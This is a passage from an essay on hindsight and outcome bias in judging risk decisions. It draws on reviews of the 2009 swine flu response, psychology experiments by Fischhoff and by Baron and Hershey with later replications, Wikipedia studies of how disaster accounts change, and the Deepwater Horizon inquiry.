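Swine flu did occur, so the dispute was about preparing for something much worse. British planners had been thinking mainly of H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between humans. The H1N1 virus that reached Britain in April 2009 spread easily and was usually mild.

Britain's health ministers asked Deirdre Hine, a physician, to review the response to the 2009 flu pandemic. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine (2010) counted 457 deaths in the United Kingdom by March 2010 and noted that the worst case in the planning framework was 750,000 additional deaths. Williams (2010), summarising her figures, puts the total cost at £1.2 billion, including about £655 million spent preparing for a pandemic.

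The low death toll was mostly good luck, since precautions can explain only a small part of the gap between 457 and 750,000 deaths. Vaccination began in late October, six months after the first British cases, and most patients had a mild illness even without it. Many of the people Hine interviewed believed that early containment measures had slowed the virus's spread, but she concluded that nobody could prove this.

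Hine nevertheless called the response "proportionate and effective", and said she had tried to use hindsight sparingly. She judged the preparations good value because vaccination costs little compared with the worth of the lives it saves. Some of her criticisms would have applied whatever the virus did. The government could choose to buy anything from 30 million to 132 million doses of vaccine, but one of its two suppliers, GSK, refused a clause that would have let the government cancel later. Hine recommended more flexible contracts. The right to cancel is valuable before anyone knows how severe a pandemic will be.

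She also criticised the phrase "reasonable worst case". Planners had chosen a reasonable worst value for each part of the scenario, and the combination was much less likely than any one of them. If three independent values each have a 1 in 20 chance, the chance of all three together is 1 in 8,000. A committee that used 1 in 20 in the listing test would overstate the value of an entry by a factor of 400.

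A week before Hine published her review, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) had condemned the handling of the pandemic. PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) complained of "the waste of large sums of public money and unjustified fears", and the PACE resolution accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of vastly overrating the danger. Paul Flynn, the British politician who prepared the underlying report, called swine flu "a pandemic that never really was", according to PharmTech's *WHO May Have Overrated H1N1 Pandemic*. Flynn was judging the response by how the pandemic turned out.

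An expert committee under Harvey Fineberg then reviewed WHO's conduct and replied, in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), that critics could reasonably rely only on what people knew at the time. In an early study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August 2009 American advisers described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, which turned out to be about five times too high. By then governments had already had to order their vaccines. The committee found no sign that commercial interests had influenced WHO, but faulted it for managing its advisers' possible conflicts of interest poorly.

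The committee applied the right standard, but the Mexican figures had a limitation that people could have recognised at the time. A study of hospital patients leaves out everyone who stayed at home with a fever, so it cannot show how dangerous an infection usually is. Hine recommended exploring ways to measure severity early in a pandemic, including blood tests across the population to find people who have already had the virus. Such tests would let researchers compare hospital patients with infected people who stayed at home.

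The Fineberg committee also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, whereas PACE had complained of waste after the same mild one. The outcome could not settle this disagreement, because the value of preparing depends on how likely a severe pandemic is and how many deaths the preparations would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that the £655 million bought ten years of protection, that the worst case has a 1% chance each year, and that the preparations would avert 1% of the deaths. They would then save an expected 75 lives a year at about £870,000 each. If the chance were 0.1%, each life saved would cost about £8.7 million. We can learn very little from the 457 deaths in 2009 and 2010 about which chance is closer to the truth.

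### What a longer register costs

One response to this uncertainty is to list more risks, but one drawback is that each risk then gets less attention. A committee that spends 20 hours a year on 50 entries can give each one 24 minutes, but with 5,000 entries it has about 14 seconds for each. Suppose that concentrating on the 50 likeliest scenarios averts 10% of the losses from them, while spreading the same effort over all 5,000 averts 5% of the losses from each. The total saving is almost the same, because the scenarios left off the shorter register cause about as much expected loss as the 50 on it. If the longer register averts less than 5%, it saves less than the shorter one.

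Long lists may also encourage boilerplate, standard wording that people copy from one entry to the next without thinking about the risk. Studies that measure boilerplate in companies' published risk statements come later. The evidence from Y2K and swine flu is mostly anecdotal and concerns checks and paperwork, not the length of registers.

Quiggin recalls serving on the board of a government organisation that had no date-critical systems. The recommended Y2K precautions still included checking its microwave ovens, and he pushed, with some success, to shift effort towards general risk management. A programmer who replied to his essay remembered completing a Y2K compliance report for a calculator program that did not use the date. Another reader said that workers knew how to "tick and flick" through such exercises to keep their bosses happy. Comments under an essay are weak evidence of how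 common this was, but they show how a long list can produce records of checks that nobody took seriously.

During the swine flu pandemic, extra work took up the time of people with scarce skills. Hine observed that staff who met direct flights from Mexico could not do other work that would have been more useful against the outbreak. The WHO review committee heard that weekly requests for data had overwhelmed some countries, and that officials there were not always convinced that anyone used the results. It also found that WHO's technical units had separately issued an unmanageable number of documents. Neither Hine nor the committee measured whether the extra work caused anyone to overlook a serious danger, which an auditor would need to know before recommending a shorter register.

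## Experiments on judging decisions after the outcome is known

Psychologists can test on a small scale whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. They give several groups the same facts about a situation but different endings, so any systematic difference between the groups' judgements must come from the ending. Nobody can do the same with the 2009 pandemic, which would mean rerunning it with a deadlier virus to see whether the same reviewers would have judged the same preparations differently.

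### Fischhoff's experiments

The standard method comes from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group and so false for three of them. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

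These are the averages for the English-speaking students, with 20 in each group.

| Outcome of the war | Estimate by students who did not know the outcome | Estimate by students who believed this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

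Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which yielded 24 comparisons like the four in the table. Believing that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and 22 of the differences were individually statistically significant. The rise appeared for false outcomes as well as true ones, so it cannot have come from students recognising what really happened.

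Only 2.1% of the students who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%, and most thought events could have gone another way.

The effect was proportionally largest for unlikely outcomes. Reading that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds readers gave it, on average, but the factor ranged from 1.2 to 3.5. In one version of the Atlanta case, the estimated probability of the outcome that seemed least likely beforehand rose from 11.2% to 30.6%, while that of the most likely outcome rose only from 43.8% to 50.8%. This pattern puts risk committees at a disadvantage, because the events they miss are often ones they thought unlikely. If the same factors applied to a risk that a committee had put at 2%, a reviewer would later put it at between 2.4% and 6.7%. In the test for listing a risk, the higher figure would more than triple the value of an entry, and a sensible omission could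 look careless. But the least likely outcome in Fischhoff's materials averaged 6.3% beforehand, so the factors may not hold for risks of 1 in 10,000.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, and Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, compared with 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 from those who knew no outcome. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a hospital's minutes after a flood may give weight to a remark about a damp basement that she would have ignored before the flood.

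Fischhoff accepted that some of this could be reasonable learning. Someone who knew of four almost identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, could reasonably raise their estimate of a Gurkha victory from 50% to 60% after hearing that the Gurkhas had won a fifth. He tested whether people could set the outcome aside when the task required it. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told.

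Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8. This last task is the closest to an investigator's, which is to work out how a danger looked to other people from the facts they had.

Fischhoff also describes a memory study he ran with Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. Too many of the events they had called very unlikely had occurred, but they remembered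 almost no such surprises. A risk committee that misremembered its estimates in this way would see little reason to change how it makes them.

### Replications and the size of the effect

Psychologists usually express this kind of effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found a *d* of 0.60 among 890 participants. If answers follow a bell curve, this means about 73% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. In Fischhoff's original experiment, slightly over 70% did.

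In a second study, with 608 participants, Chen and colleagues repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff about scientific findings. Participants read descriptions of experiments, with or without a result, and judged what would happen in future. Knowing a result again affected their judgements (*d* = 0.40).

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in a preprint also called *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the first of these experiments with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. In an additional analysis, they pooled all their comparisons and found a small effect (*d* = 0.12). Their abstract gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.37. Such an interval is normally centred on the estimate, so one of the three numbers may be a misprint.

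Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the two replications. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, as Fischhoff's design suggests, each comparison had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.60. The chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 was about 12%, so their main test cannot rule out a small bias. Differences in the participants, the translation or the procedure could explain the gap, but finding out which would take further replications.

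FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts and one successful attempt to replicate Fischhoff's paper. The record is probably better than this suggests, because the atlas may have counted one dataset twice. The second failed attempt, Pinto (2024), has nearly the same title as the Brazilian preprint and reports its main result in nearly the same words.

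Two meta-analyses of the older studies found average effects of similar size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, analysed 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, analysed 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.42). A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size.

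The average effect for disasters could be lower. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A disaster is both a real event and a bad outcome. In addition, 83 of the 95 studies were published, and journals have tended to prefer positive results.

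A *d* of between 0.3 and 0.4, a modest effect, is probably the best general estimate. At that size, about 62% to 66% of people who know an outcome would rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it would, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated how many people would change a decision because of the bias. Their estimates ranged from nobody to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. On a panel of twelve, 27% would be about three people, enough to change a close vote.

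Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. The Brazilian result is a reason to doubt that the bias is equally strong everywhere, but given how many studies have found it, the result is weak evidence that the bias doesn't exist.

### Outcome bias when everyone knows the odds

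To study outcome bias separately from hindsight bias, researchers have to stop participants from revising their probability estimates. Baron and Hershey therefore stated in their bypass case that 8% of patients die from the operation. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician's decision to operate an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in the result, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher after a success.

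Many individual judgements showed no bias. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the pairs, rated the successful version higher in 44%, and rated the failed version higher in 9%. But each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not taken outcomes into account, but all four had rated successes higher on average, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. A reviewer's sincere statement that she disregarded the result is therefore weak evidence that she did.

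One objection is that the students may have suspected the physician of knowing something the text left out. In their third experiment, Baron and Hershey used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could have known more than the students were told. A man could take either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Forty students, using a scale from −30 to 30, rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Risk committees are mostly not judged by the results of options they passed up, since nobody finds out what would have happened under a different register.

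In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version.

| Who decided to operate | Average rating when the operation succeeded | Average rating when it failed | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are about two to three times the average for hindsight bias. They are also larger than the 0.53 and 0.21 found in the original experiment, although the difference in design makes the two sets hard to compare. Seeing only one version is more realistic, because an investigator reading about a hospital that flooded never sees the same hospital in a year when the river stayed low. However, Aiyer and colleagues used only one scenario, which they suggest may be unusually effective.

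The replication's results also differ from the original study's on what people believe. Most of Baron and Hershey's few respondents thought that outcomes should not count. In the replication only 44 people took that view, and the average answer was well above the midpoint of the scale, towards "definitely yes". Those 44 still rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded (*d* = 0.64). So outcome bias has two sources, which an audit firm would have to deal with separately. Some reviewers think outcomes are relevant and need to be persuaded otherwise, while others already agree that they are irrelevant but are influenced anyway.

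Most people didn't condemn the physician after a failure. His average rating was still slightly positive, but ratings varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.55 after a failure and 0.84 after a success. Two reviewers are therefore more likely to disagree about a decision if it ended badly than if it ended well.

Professionals with real stakes can also overreact to results. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Lefgren, Platt and Price in which basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when it was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. Aiyer and colleagues also mention a study suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias, and another suggesting that reminding professionals of their professional identity strengthens it.

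### Judging other people's precautions

Baron and Hershey's second experiment included a decision very like leaving a risk off a register. A woman had a 5% chance of a cancer that would be harder to treat if doctors found it late. She and her physician had agreed not to treat it immediately unless the probability reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of real cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. The probability of cancer after a positive X-ray is

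(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23, or about 17%.

Even a positive result would have left the probability below 20%, so the X-ray should not have changed what the physician did next. Because it also had costs and dangers, the right decision was not to order it. Forty-one students rated the decision on a scale from −30 to 30. In the versions where the physician ordered the X-ray, it came back negative.

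| Physician's decision | Average rating when the woman had cancer | Average rating when she did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the X-ray | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Did not order it | −9.3 | −1.0 |

Outcome bias accounts for the differences of 5.6 and 8.3 points within the rows, but the differences between the rows are larger. Students rated ordering the useless X-ray when it missed a cancer higher than correctly omitting it when there was no cancer. In a later experiment with the same case, the ratings were 13.4 and 18.7 for ordering the X-ray and −11.0 and −10.5 for not ordering it. Participants also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale where 50 is average, giving about 76 to the one who ordered the useless test and about 47 to the one who correctly omitted it.

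The students probably didn't do the calculation, and without it a test looks prudent. Similarly, a reviewer may prefer the committee with the longer risk register even when the outcome is hidden from her. She needs to work out whether each omitted entry would have been worth the resources it required.

Baron and Hershey also discuss an earlier study by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), in which nurses read about poor work by a colleague, such as leaving a bed railing down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. Nurses who read about a fall thought it had been more likely and held the colleague more responsible. The two judgements were not significantly linked once the researchers controlled for the outcome, which suggests that blame did not rise simply because the fall seemed more likely.

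Baron and Hershey explain why this study is less conclusive than the roulette experiment. The colleague at the bedside would have known whether the patient was alert or sleeping restlessly, but the nurses who read the description did not. They could reasonably infer from the fall that he had been restless, and that leaving the railing down had therefore been riskier than it sounded. "Responsible" is also ambiguous, since people may use it to say how much punishment somebody deserves, which can depend on the damage.

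Courts face the problem of hindsight bias whenever they decide whether somebody was negligent. Roese and Vohs note that the law of many nations allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time. They cite six studies as evidence that hindsight bias still affects judgements of a defendant's conduct, including Kamin and Rachlinski's (1995) experiment on a city's precautions against flooding. Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) report that the bias critically affects clinicians' assessments of the quality of care when they review old case notes.

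Lowe, Reckers and colleagues studied how judges and jurors assess an auditor's work after a client has got into trouble, and Roese and Vohs list auditing among the fields in which researchers have documented hindsight bias. They also cite Jennings, Lowe and Reckers (1998) as evidence that the bias is stronger when an outcome has a simple causal explanation than when its causes are ambiguous. A reviewer should therefore expect more hindsight bias in a case with a simple explanation, such as a flooded generator, than in one where ten small faults combined, even if the small faults were easier to foresee.

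No participant in these experiments judged a risk register. The bypass and X-ray cases also included exact probabilities, which registers often lack. When probabilities are vague, both hindsight bias and outcome bias can affect judgments, so reviewers of real registers could do worse than the students did.

### When an outcome is evidence about a decision

The experiments on outcome bias were designed so that participants could learn nothing from the outcome. But real reviewers often cannot see everything the decision maker knew, and Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is then fair evidence about the information they are missing.

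A reviewer can correctly draw a strong conclusion about a decision from its outcome, as an invented example shows. A hospital's register did not mention flooding, and nobody wrote down why. Either the committee had a survey showing the site was safe, or it never considered flooding. Suppose that hospitals with such a survey have a 0.1% chance of flooding each year, that those that never considered flooding have a 2% chance, and that the reviewer initially thinks the two explanations equally likely. If the hospital floods, the odds become 20 to 1 that the committee never considered flooding, a probability of about 95%.

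A year without a flood would have lowered the probability that the committee never looked only slightly, from 50% to 49.5%. This asymmetry can look like bias, but it is correct because a dry year was almost certain whether or not the committee had looked.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions that the reviewer should be able to defend. The first is that half of such committees never look. If nine in ten do look, the flood raises the probability that this one didn't from 10% to 69%, which is a large change but leaves considerable doubt. The second is that hospitals that commission surveys flood less often than those that don't. If they flood just as often, because the surveys are poor or every site is equally exposed, the flood is no evidence of whether this committee looked.

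If the minutes then turn up and show that the committee had read a survey estimating the risk at 0.1%, the reviewer no longer has to infer from the flood whether anyone looked into it. She may still suspect that the survey was wrong, but that is a question about the surveyor's work and whether the committee had reason to doubt it.

When minutes are missing, it is therefore reasonable to give the outcome more weight. Baron and Hershey add that judging by outcomes is especially appropriate when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. If reviewers had to ignore every outcome, a committee would benefit from keeping no notes, since nobody could then show that it had reasoned badly. But keeping no notes is itself a fault, and a reviewer can criticise it even in a hospital that has never flooded.

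Interviews are a poor substitute for notes written at the time. The participants in the Nixon study misremembered their own estimates within months. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Carli (1999) in which people read about a romantic encounter. A week later, those whose version ended in rape remembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending, while those whose version had no such ending remembered a more typical encounter. A committee member who recalls after a flood that "we were always uneasy about that basement" may be sincerely mistaken.

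Baron and Hershey allow that it can make sense to punish people more severely when the consequences are worse, because it is usually hard to find out what they knew and because a simple rule sets a clearer precedent. A regulator can therefore fine a flooded hospital without believing that its committee reasoned worse than the committee at a hospital that did not flood. These reasons do not justify using the outcome to judge how well the committee reasoned, which is what an auditor has to report on.

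Hindsight bias may also be partly a by-product of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people estimated values for a set of objects and later tried to recall their estimates. Learning the true values of other objects in the same domain was enough to distort their memories, and their estimates for new objects also improved. Similarly, an auditor who reads about floods at other hospitals may estimate flood risk more accurately afterwards but misremember how she judged it before.

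### Which remedies reduce the bias

Instructing people to ignore the outcome has little effect. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the average rise by about two points at most. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* also reports that explicit warnings have no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it than in other studies, but it was larger in studies that had tried to increase it.

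That average covers many different techniques and could hide one that works. Roese and Vohs think that encouraging people to consider other causal explanations for an outcome can reduce hindsight bias. To explain why, they cite Dawes (1993), who argued that people looking ahead can see that many causes might lead to many results, but looking back they fix on the one result that occurred and forget the role of chance. A reviewer who has to describe how the same winter could have passed without a flood must consider the other results again.

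The wording of such an exercise probably matters. Asking "How else could this have turned out?" draws attention to results that did not occur, while asking "What would have prevented it?" draws it to a single cause, such as a pump that nobody serviced. Simple causal explanations are associated with stronger hindsight bias, so the second question could make the flood seem more foreseeable. Investigators still have to ask it to prevent the next flood, but they would do better to establish first what the committee could have known.

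In his review, Fischhoff is more cautious than Roese and Vohs, writing only that helping people to reconstruct their past perspective "might help". Good records make reconstruction easier. Roese and Vohs report that people who think more thoroughly about a question and their answer at the time recall the answer more accurately later, which reduces the bias. A committee that writes three sentences on why it rejected a risk does that kind of thinking and also creates a record to check memories against.

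There is less evidence on reducing outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Sezer and colleagues (2016) in which drawing people's attention to the decision makers' intentions before asking for an evaluation reduced the bias. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, students who rated both versions of a case gave them equal ratings almost half the time, and the bias was smaller than in the replication, where each person saw one version. A reviewer might therefore benefit from rating the same decision twice, once with the disaster and once without it. But the two experiments also differed in their participants and setting, and the students who saw both versions were still biased on average.

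Withholding the outcome is the only remedy that removes hindsight bias by design. The students in Fischhoff's experiments who read the passage without being told an outcome in effect tested this remedy, and they avoided the whole 10.8-point rise. The benefit for outcome bias is harder to state because neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included a group that rated the bypass decision without learning how the operation went. Such a group would presumably have rated the physician somewhere between 0.45 and 1.81, but without knowing where, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from harshness after failure and how much from generosity after success.

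Hiding the outcome from reviewers is difficult outside a laboratory. Fischhoff chose obscure events so that participants would not know what had happened, but the disasters that lead to inquiries are often famous. Even reviewers who do not know the case may guess that something went wrong because they were asked to review it. Including files from organisations that had no disaster would make that guess less reliable.

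Choosing which memos and minutes go into the file can also introduce hindsight bias into a blind review. Fischhoff's relevance ratings show that people who know an outcome pick out different facts as important. If an investigator who knows about the flood reduces 4,000 pages to 40, the remark about the damp basement will probably be among them, and a reviewer who has never heard of the flood will think the committee ignored an obvious warning. It is safer to choose the pages by a rule fixed in advance, such as including every set of minutes from the previous two years.

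## Inquiry reports and other accounts written after disasters

People who write accounts of disasters usually know how events ended when they choose which facts to include. In Fischhoff's experiments, knowing the ending changed which facts people thought relevant, so it should also affect what writers put in their accounts. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of its articles, so researchers can check this by comparing what volunteers wrote about a power station before an accident with what they wrote two months after it.

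### Wikipedia before and after the event

Aileen Oeberst and four colleagues made this comparison using German Wikipedia articles on 33 events. One of the four, von der Beck (2018), reprints the study in her dissertation, *I knew it all along*. The events were elections, official decisions, personal decisions, disasters, sports results and scientific discoveries. For each event, the team took the last version of the article before it, the first version after it and the version from eight weeks later. Ten people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how strongly each version suggested that a particular event was likely.

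Only the articles about disasters became more suggestive. The first version after a disaster was no more suggestive than the last version before it. The whole increase appeared in the eight-week version, after contributors had had time to add explanations. They hardly ever wrote outright that the event was no surprise. The English article on the Fukushima nuclear plant became more suggestive mainly because contributors added facts that were already known before the 2011 disaster, such as the risks of that type of reactor.

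The team also counted words linked to causes, certainty and insight. The share of these words rose slightly across all six kinds of event, from 3.15% before the event to 3.49% eight weeks after it. The human ratings are probably the better measure, because the word count also included words such as "maybe", which usually express doubt, and it failed to detect any difference in the laboratory experiment described below.

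Individuals show hindsight bias about elections, so Wikipedia's rules may have kept it out of its election articles. Contributors have to cite reliable sources and write neutrally, so someone who thinks a result was obvious needs a source that says so. After a disaster, such sources are plentiful. An article whose explanations are all true and properly referenced will still mislead if nobody adds the facts that had made the disaster seem unlikely.

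A more suggestive article is not necessarily worse, since the earlier version may have left out risks it should have mentioned. The sample also contained only six disasters, all involving subjects that already had articles.

### Writing about a dam that collapsed

The same team then ran an experiment in which every writer had the same evidence. They gave 176 people eleven invented newspaper cuttings about a dam in the Spanish Pyrenees. One described its state-of-the-art construction, and another reported protests about its safety. Some participants also read that the dam had collapsed in 1993. Everyone learned Wikipedia's rules and spent 35 to 40 minutes writing an article about the dam, alone or in a group of three.

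Three raters scored how strongly each article suggested a disaster, without knowing which condition it came from. Articles by people who knew about the collapse averaged 2.49 out of 5, and the others 1.92. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, or roughly twice the average effect of hindsight bias on private judgements. Working in a group made no difference. Most participants had followed the rules, citing their sources and writing neutrally.

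Some of the difference in ratings could reflect the raters' hindsight bias instead of the writers'. An encyclopedia article about a collapsed dam would normally mention the collapse, and a rater who reads this may find the rest of the article more ominous. Articles with higher ratings did tend to come from people who thought the collapse more likely and more inevitable, which suggests that the writers were biased too. But knowing about the collapse raised both the ratings and those beliefs, which could by itself produce part of the link.

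In other ways the experiment may understate the problem. Participants learned of the collapse only after reading the cuttings, whereas investigators know about the disaster from the start and read every document in light of it. The researchers expect knowing the outcome first to produce a stronger bias.

### What readers take from these accounts

Von der Beck also reports experiments on people who read such articles. One used the 2009 accident at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Siberia, which killed 75 people. Some participants read general information about the station and a short notice of the accident and its cause, while others read the Wikipedia article as it stood eight weeks after the accident. In two more experiments, people who already knew of the Fukushima disaster read the article on the plant, in either the version from before the disaster or the version from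 eight weeks after the disaster began.

| Readers | Event | Likelihood | Inevitability | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 people who had not heard of the accident | Siberian power station | Higher, but could be chance | Higher | No clear change |
| 446 people in six countries | Fukushima | Higher | No clear change | Higher |
| 59 Americans | Fukushima | Higher | No clear change | Higher |
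| 85 Vietnamese | Fukushima | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Reading the later article usually made the disaster look more predictable, but not always in the same respect. Foreseeability ratings rose most among the Americans, from an average of 2.69 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. The Vietnamese readers' ratings hardly changed, and the researchers could not establish why.

Some of these increases may reflect legitimate learning, because the later articles included true information about causes that the other readers did not have. To isolate the bias, researchers would need a version that gave as much space to the facts that had pointed towards safety.

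### How far this applies to inquiries

An inquiry has months or years, expert staff and often the power to demand documents. It can find out what a manager knew on a given date, which a Wikipedia contributor usually cannot do. But a larger archive also makes it easier to find a worrying memo, and inquiries exist to explain what happened. In the Wikipedia study, the bias appeared in the articles written after there had been time for explanations to develop.

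Hindsight bias may affect investigators even before they establish the cause. Days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, von der Beck asked 432 people what had probably happened to it. A year later, with the aircraft still missing, 100 of them answered again. Those asked for their current opinion put the chance of a technical failure at 50%, up from 20%. Those asked to recall their original answers remembered putting it at 41%, when they had put it at 21%. The exact figures are uncertain because so many people dropped out. Still, a plausible theory seems to be enough to distort memory, and witnesses who give evidence two years after a disaster have usually heard several.

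Techniques for reducing hindsight bias seem to work better when people receive them before writing. Nestler, Oeberst and Meuer (2021), in *Debiasing media articles*, repeated the dam experiment with 164 people and gave some of them such techniques. The techniques reduced bias in both the writers and their articles when people received them before writing, but had no effect when people received them afterwards as a prompt to revise. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022), in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, then looked for the causes of the bias in a field study and three more experiments.

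Before a British public inquiry publishes a significant criticism of someone, the chair must send that person a warning letter and allow time for a reply. This safeguard may work better than asking students to reread their own articles, because the person criticised has a strong motive to find evidence against the criticism. But the letters go only to people involved in the disaster, so nobody has a reason to write in about warnings elsewhere that no disaster followed.

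A more direct test would give reviewers the same real case with different endings. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias in the Process*, took a case from published reports of independent investigations into homicides by National Health Service (NHS) patients. They showed focus groups of doctors versions of the case that ended in suicide, homicide or no incident. Focus groups can show how doctors reason about such a case but cannot measure how large the bias is.

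No experiment has measured how much hindsight affects a full inquiry. The alternative is to read inquiry reports and check what the organisation had written down before the disaster and how specific the warnings were. Readers can also check whether anyone looked for equally serious warnings about other dangers, or for the same gap at similar organisations.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean. Eleven people died. President Obama appointed a national commission, which published *Deep Water* in January 2011.

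BP had identified the risk of a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas. In the exploration plan it filed with the regulator in 2009, BP called a large spill unlikely but gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, more than twice the flow that government scientists later estimated. Under the definitions used here, the disaster was therefore a listed danger whose treatment failed rather than a miss.

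The commission mainly criticized how BP managed risk after the planning stage. BP's experts reviewed the well's original design, and changes to the design needed formal approval. But the team changed its procedure for temporarily sealing the well several times in the last days before the blowout, apparently without any formal risk analysis. A risk register drawn up during planning cannot cover a procedure written in the final week, so whether anyone updated the Macondo register in April matters more than whether it mentioned blowouts.

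One warning came four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea. Gas entered the well while the crew were replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater, after a pressure test that they believed the well had passed. The Deepwater Horizon crew were doing the same thing when their well blew out, and they had not received the presentation or the notice that Transocean had prepared about the North Sea incident.

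That warning was specific and dated, but its importance depends partly on how many others there were. Suppose a company has 200 unresolved warnings, each with a 0.1% chance a year of leading to disaster. The company has an 18% chance of a disaster in any year and a 63% chance over five years. Whichever disaster occurs, investigators will find a specific, dated warning that nobody acted on, and they will probably not mention the other 199. The commission's account of the North Sea incident does not give the number of comparable notices Transocean had issued.

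The other main warning can be judged without such a count. On the day of the blowout, the crew reduced the pressure in the well to test whether the cement at the bottom was holding. Pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew and BP's supervisors accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and carried on. The test's only purpose was to detect a leak, so they could have seen that the result mattered without knowing that an explosion would follow.

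The commission concluded that the failures "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, objected that the commission was judging a whole industry by one accident. The commission did have some comparative evidence, since offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters between 2004 and 2009. But most deaths at work do not involve blowouts, so this is only indirect evidence about the risk of a blowout.

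In June 2010, members of Congress compared the oil-spill response plans of five large companies. BP's plan for the Gulf mentioned protecting walruses, which do not live there. The other four plans were nearly identical to BP's, and three of them also mentioned walruses. The similarity supports the charge that the industry had prepared badly for a spill. It also means a careless plan did not distinguish BP from companies that had no such disaster, so its likelihood ratio as a warning sign would have been close to 1.

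### Buncefield

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The vapour formed a cloud and exploded, injuring 43 people but killing nobody. The people responsible had understood the danger of an overflow much better than the danger of such a violent explosion.

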